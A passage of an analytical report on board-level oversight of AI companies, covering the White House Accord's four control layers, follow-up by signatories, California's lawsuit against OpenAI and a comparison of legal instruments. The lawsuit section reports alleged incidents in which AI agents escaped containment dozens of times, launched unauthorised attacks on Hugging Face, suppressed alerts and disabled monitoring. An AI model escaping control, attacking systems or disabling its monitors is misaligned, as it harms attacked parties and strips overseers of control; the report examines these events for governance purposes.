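Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028. Regular audits could strengthen the third line of defence at these companies. How much they help will depend largely on whether the auditor reports to the directors or to the executives whose work is under review. Until 2028, directors who want an audit will have to commission one.

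### The White House Accord

The main federal instrument is a voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

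Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow instructions, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
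3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from all the others and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The first layer covers work inside the company before any release. The fourth layer gives directors reports from people outside management, which earlier boards often lacked. These reports would also change the directors' legal position, because a director who has received an auditor's report of a broken monitor can no longer say that nobody warned her. A shareholder would then find it much easier to show that she had consciously ignored the problem.

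The Accord does not explicitly give the committee the power to stop a release or a training run. A duty to ensure that problems are fixed could imply such a power, because some problems cannot be fixed while a model keeps running. The duty could also mean only asking for a progress report every quarter. A committee would be wise to settle this with the full board before it receives its first report of a serious problem.

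The companies have a lot of freedom in the third layer too. According to Business Standard, the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can choose who examines it and, within limits, what the examination covers.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court as an agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while saying that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. One of the companies that the Accord will bind helped to write it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. The company's involvement may help to explain why none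 of the four layers takes a decision away from a chief executive, though it does not make them a bad design.

### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies to set dates, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

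The promise about directors is the weakest of these, because the companies agreed to hire an auditor but will only aim to hold a meeting. The schedule is also tight. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month before the committee met, and the standards for judging the company might be only hours old. The summer's pilot review at OpenAI showed that a month is still enough to learn something. The first meeting could sensibly cover what the auditor may examine and leave the verdict on compliance for later.

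OpenAI seems closest to having all four layers, with its Safety and Security Committee and four outside assessors. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company that trains the models, and the assessors do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is roughly the auditor's job in the third layer.

Anthropic already has a two-member safety and risk committee and a policy that provides for outside reviews. The Standard's account of the company's investor filing does not link the committee to the Accord. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director but is not on the committee. Adding a third member with technical experience would be a small burden on the company.

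Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia took part in the December meeting, but none seems to have publicly named a new committee for the purpose. They may not need one, because American rules already require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and a company could meet the fourth layer by adding a line to that committee's charter. Where a founder controls the votes, though, the committee's independence depends mainly on whether members could lose their seats by opposing the person who signed the Accord.

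### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Besides asking for promises, California has sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. No court has ruled on any of his claims.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment "without proper oversight" to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages.

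OpenAI itself has published some of the facts, including the attack, the earlier warnings and the agents' control of internal systems. The dispute is mainly about what the company knew and whether its assurances were misleading. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

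Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, summarises the state's allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised attacks. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents that many times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

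Bonta sued under two broad, older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This is an unusual use of nuisance law, and a judge may doubt that it applies to software tests. If it does, the state could act against a dangerous practice before a catastrophe, which it could not do through a claim for damages.

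The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer as a violation. Even so, the changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

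OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. His point about other companies is partly persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but it supports suing more companies better than it supports dismissing this case. The nonprofits behind the separate complaint have asked for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Under California law, they must first show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

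Bonta also had a financial reason to hesitate. AI companies brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Regulators who depend on an industry's taxes can face some of the same pressure as directors who own shares in the company they oversee.

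The opening paragraphs of the complaint blame OpenAI's "internal culture" and do not name the Safety and Security Committee or any director. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's public statement, which also focuses on culture. But one of the two named defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board appoints the committee, so a court order could affect how the committee works. A judge or a settlement might require prompt reports to directors about escaped agents, much as Boeing's settlement changed its board. Bonta can separately enforce the committee's existing powers through the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the state in 2025.

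The committee may also be relevant to the case through its newest member, Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI. The complaint attributes to "current and former employees" a warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The wording closely matches a statement Christiano published when he joined the committee. Directors may become less frank in public if a state can quote their warnings against their company. It would be better for everyone else if they learned instead that a director who has warned of a danger in writing will find it hard to explain doing nothing about it.

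The lawsuit could give the White House Accord some indirect legal force. Part of the state's case is that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards. If a company told the public that an independent committee oversaw its controls, and the committee never met, a state could make the same accusation. Keeping the promise would still be voluntary, but falsely claiming to have kept it might be illegal.

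### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Is it binding? | What it asks of the board | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's oversight duty | Yes | Try in good faith to set up reporting on central risks, and respond to warnings | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Public benefit corporation status | Yes | Balance profit, the people affected and the stated purpose | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less |
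| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the binding AI Act | Give oversight to a committee of directors or another independent body, with enough resources | European Commission, under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Receive staff reports at least quarterly, and carry out any role in the company's framework | Attorney general; employees in retaliation cases |
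| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No specific role, though the company must describe its internal governance | State authorities |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Directors could use the annual audits as a second source of information | State authorities |
| White House Accord | No | Appoint an independent committee to oversee controls, receive reports and ensure repairs | Nobody directly |
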